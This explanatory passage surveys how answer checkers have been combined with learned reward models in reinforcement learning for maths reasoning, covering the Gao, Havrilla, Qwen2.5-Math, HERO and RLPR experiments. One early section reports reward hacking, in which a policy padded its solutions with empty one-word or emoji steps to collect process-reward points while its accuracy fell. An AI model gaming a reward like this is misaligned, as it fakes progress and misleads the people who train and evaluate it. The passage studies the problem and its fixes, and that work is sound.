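Gao and colleagues kept the answer check in every run and asked whether a learned score improved on it. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving 5 points for a correct answer and adding either one ORM score for the whole solution or a PRM score for each step. Both reward models had 1.5 billion parameters too. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent:

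| Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With ORM | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With PRM, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With PRM, clipped and differenced | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The ORM barely changed the model's accuracy or the length of its solutions. The PRM cut accuracy to less than half its starting value within one pass through the training data, while solutions kept getting longer. The model had learned to add steps that did nothing, and eventually its steps were single words or emoji. The PRM gave a step consisting of the word "nothing" a score of 0.13, so 39 such steps would earn slightly more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

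Gao and colleagues fixed this with two changes. One of them, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. With a threshold of 0.7, a score of 0.9 becomes 0 and a score of 0.3 becomes −0.4.

Differencing drops the last step's score, then subtracts from each remaining score the one that follows it, if any. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the rewards become 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The learned rewards from any step before the last to the end add up to that step's own score. From the second step, they total 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. Padding the solution with extra steps after a given step therefore can't raise that step's total.

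With both changes, the PRM brought accuracy to 31.44 per cent, 0.86 points above the answer check alone. The gain is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 5,000 problems. It is more believable because the researchers saw improvements, usually small, on nearly every measure across six Qwen models.

### The same null result with expert iteration

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, also added an ORM to a reward for right answers, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tried both PPO and expert iteration. On GSM8K, the percentages solved with a single answer were:

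| Starting model | Method | Answer check, 7B | With ORM, 7B | Answer check, 13B | With ORM, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Expert iteration | 48 | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| Fine-tuned | PPO | 44 | 46 | 51 | 51 |
| Pretrained | Expert iteration | 31 | 28 | 40 | 37 |
| Pretrained | PPO | 32 | 29 | 41 | 38 |

The ORM gave one small gain for a fine-tuned model and a consistent loss of 3 points for pretrained ones. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, it made a difference of a point or less with PPO. Fine-tuned models reached their final accuracy with fewer sampled solutions when they had the ORM, so it could still save computation.

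Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. In their experiments, the models mostly became more reliable at producing solutions they could already produce occasionally. A more informative reward cannot reinforce approaches that the policy never tries.

*Tülu 3* found that adding a reward model's scores to the checker's reward mostly added noise. This is weaker evidence about ORMs, because the scores came from a general preference model that had not been trained specifically to judge mathematics.

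The same model still worked well for initializing PPO's value function. Errors there mostly make the updates noisier, while errors in the reward change which responses the policy learns to produce.

### Why the experiments disagree

Uesato's team chose solutions for the model to imitate, while Gao's used PPO. A flawed score should do less damage in selection, because the model imitates only text that it has already written. Choosing one solution in 96 gives a modest KL divergence of about 3.6 by the best-of-n formula, whereas PPO can keep moving the model towards whatever scores well. But Havrilla's team also used expert iteration with 96 samples per problem on GSM8K, and the ORM still didn't help, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

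Over-optimisation explains the failure of the PRM, which gave unlimited reward for writing more steps. The ORM in the same experiments left accuracy unchanged. Over-optimisation does not explain this result, because it would have lowered accuracy.

A more likely reason is that the ORM had less influence in Gao's experiments than in Uesato's. Uesato's experiments used only the ORM's score to choose which solution the model learned from. In Gao's, the score could add at most 1 point to a reward that already gave 5 for a correct answer, so even a very informative score would have changed the ranking of solutions only slightly.

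The strength of the reward model probably also matters. Uesato's explanation requires an ORM that can recognise a faulty step, which is plausible for a 70-billion-parameter model grading school arithmetic. A 1.5-billion-parameter model grading competition problems may rely on superficial signs of a correct answer, which add nothing when the answer is already checked. Havrilla's models are between these in size but were trained on the same easy problems as Uesato's, so their result is harder to explain this way.

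The teams also measured different things. Only Uesato's team had people check the reasoning, so an ORM that made the reasoning sounder without changing how many final answers were right would look useless in the other experiments. None of these experiments varies the training method, the ORM's influence and the ORM's size one at a time, so the evidence doesn't establish which matters most.

### Ranking solutions within right and wrong

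A combined reward can limit the harm a reward model does by letting it rank right answers among themselves and wrong answers among themselves, but never place a wrong answer above a right one. For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues used

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

where r_m is the reward model's score, which can be any number, and r_v is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. A right answer therefore always earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0:

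| Answer | Reward model's score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0.88 |
| Right | −4 | 0.12 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.12 |
| Wrong | −4 | −0.88 |

Every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, however badly the reward model misjudges them. But training can still make a right answer less probable, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Suppose a group contains three right answers, which the reward model scores 4, 4 and −4, and one wrong answer, which it scores −4. The mean reward is 0.25. The third right answer gets a reward of only 0.12, so its advantage is negative and training makes it less probable. This is desirable if the answer's reasoning is bad, but harmful if the reward model is mistaken.

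The formula also depends on the absolute level of the reward model's scores, which training does not fix. Yang's team trained the model on six solutions to each of 618,000 problems, labelled using the answer key, but the loss only compared solutions' scores with each other. Scores of −1 and 1 satisfy this loss exactly as well as scores of 8 and 10, yet the formula's σ term turns −1 and 1 into 0.38 and 0.62, and 8 and 10 into 0.98 and 0.99. If all the scores on a problem were high, the reward model would therefore have almost no influence.

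The reward model was seldom needed to supply a signal when the answer check gave none. The team trained only on problems that earlier models had solved in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts, and sampled 32 solutions to each. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, the chance that all 32 fail is about 1 in 10,000. The answer check therefore nearly always accepted some solutions and rejected others, and the reward model refined the ranking.

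It is unclear how much that refinement improved the model, because the paper's main tables compare finished models that also differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data. The tables provide better evidence that the reward model helps select solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 per cent on MATH. With eight solutions to choose from, it scored 88.5 per cent when the reward model chose and 87.1 per cent when the most common answer was used.

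### HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested a similar combination against both of its parts. Their method, HERO, divides the responses to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

rejected response: r = −α + 2α · s

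accepted response: r = (1 − β) + 2β · s

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges are separate only if α + β is less than 1, but the paper allows each constant to be as high as 1. If both were 0.6, a rejected response could receive as much as 0.6 and an accepted one as little as 0.4. The researchers recommend values of α from 0.05 to 0.2, which are small enough to leave a wide gap between the ranges.

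HERO also provides a signal when the checker rejects every response, which an ordinary checker can't do in GRPO. Suppose the reward model gives four rejected responses scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1. With α at 0.05, their rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. If the developer then divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as with α at 0.2. In such a group, a small α therefore doesn't reduce the reward model's influence on the policy.

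Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time, after some initial fine-tuning. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, specialises in mathematics. They sorted the problems by whether a program could easily check the answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, which before reinforcement learning was 48.2 on the easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
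|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every comparison, beating the checker alone by 2.3 to 9.4 points. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, the lead was 2.3 to 6.8 points. This is the strongest evidence for combining a reward model with a checker, partly because the researchers also trained with each reward by itself.

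The checker alone also beat the reward model alone in five of the six rows. The exception was training on hard-to-check problems and testing on easily checked ones, where the policy trained with the checker scored 47.4, slightly below its starting point. The paper's text describes this score as an average on hard-to-check tests, but its table lists it under the easily checked ones. The reward model's scores on all four easily checked tests are identical after training on hard-to-check and on mixed problems, which looks like a copying error.

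### Where HERO's gains come from

Tao and colleagues measured how well the reward model and several checking programs recognised correct answers among 750 responses to problems chosen to be hard for programs to check. The best program, a version of Math-Verify, accepted 68.4 per cent of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. With scores of at least 3 counted as correct, the reward model accepted 84.2 per cent of the right answers but also 33.5 per cent of the wrong ones. The program was the better judge of correctness as measured by J, which is how much learning signal survives random errors. Its J was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the reward model, and no other threshold in the paper gives the reward model a noticeably higher J.

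But the checker missed nearly a third of the right answers, and HERO puts those among the rejected responses. If the reward model ranks them highest in that group, they earn slightly more than the wrong ones. This fits another result in the paper, where spreading out only the rewards of rejected responses, while giving every accepted response the same reward, raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 per cent on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent on hard-to-check ones. Spreading out the rewards of accepted responses mattered less.

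Some of HERO's advantage may therefore come from making up for the verifier's false negatives. A better verifier could reduce these directly, as in Huang's experiments with a language model that rechecked rejected answers. The rest of the advantage may come from real differences among wrong solutions. The comparison with Math-Verify alone doesn't separate these two effects.

HERO also gives each prompt a weight between 0.5 and 2, with larger weights for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary more. The weighting raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 per cent on easily checked tests, and from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 hard-to-check problems. The paper's formula multiplies the reward by this weight, but multiplying every reward in a group by the same number has no effect if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. The weight can affect training only if the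 developer skips this division or applies the weight to the advantages.

A larger reward model didn't help much. When its size increased from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 62.8 per cent on easily checked tests but fell from 73.2 to 71.4 per cent on HardVerify-Math, where 1.8 points is four or five problems. If the reward model's strength explains why Uesato's ORM worked and Gao's didn't, the benefit of greater strength evidently levels off.

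### Partial credit without a reward model

VeriGate, the 2026 method that uses a PRM only when every response in a group fails, had average gains over its checker similar to the smaller of HERO's gains. Both methods apply the answer check first, then use the learned score to distinguish between responses that the check treats as equal.

Developers can also get graded scores without training a reward model. After the policy has written its reasoning, *RLPR* uses the average probability that the policy assigns to the tokens of the reference answer as the reward. If the reasoning leads clearly to 200, the policy should assign "200" a high probability.

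Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, such a score ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one about 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 61 per cent for a rule-based checker, counting ties as half, and 69 per cent for a model-based verifier. General questions often have answers in words, which suit rule-based checkers poorly, so these figures don't apply to mathematics. The score still undervalues correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Results for the same method also vary between papers that use different graders, which makes the method hard to compare with others.

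On mathematics problems with a reliable checker, *RLPR* adds the probability score to the checker's verdict and reports a further improvement. Its example of 199 and 200 is not always a good guide, because a response of 199 instead of 200 may come from a small slip in a sound solution or from a habit of counting one too few, which deserves no credit. In Egashira's planted-error experiments, accuracy stalled when the checker gave full reward to answers close to the correct one.

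A checker can also give partial credit without a trained network to judge the result. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for images and text trained with verifiers on tasks that have a correct answer and with learned preference models on open-ended requests. For locating an object in an image, one of the rewards is the area shared by the model's region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. If each region has an area of 4 and they share an area of 2, they cover 6 in total, and the reward is 0.33. Moving the model's region closer to the object raises the reward. This works because distance from the correct region is a fair measure of error, and a similar measure is much harder to define for a chain of mathematical reasoning.
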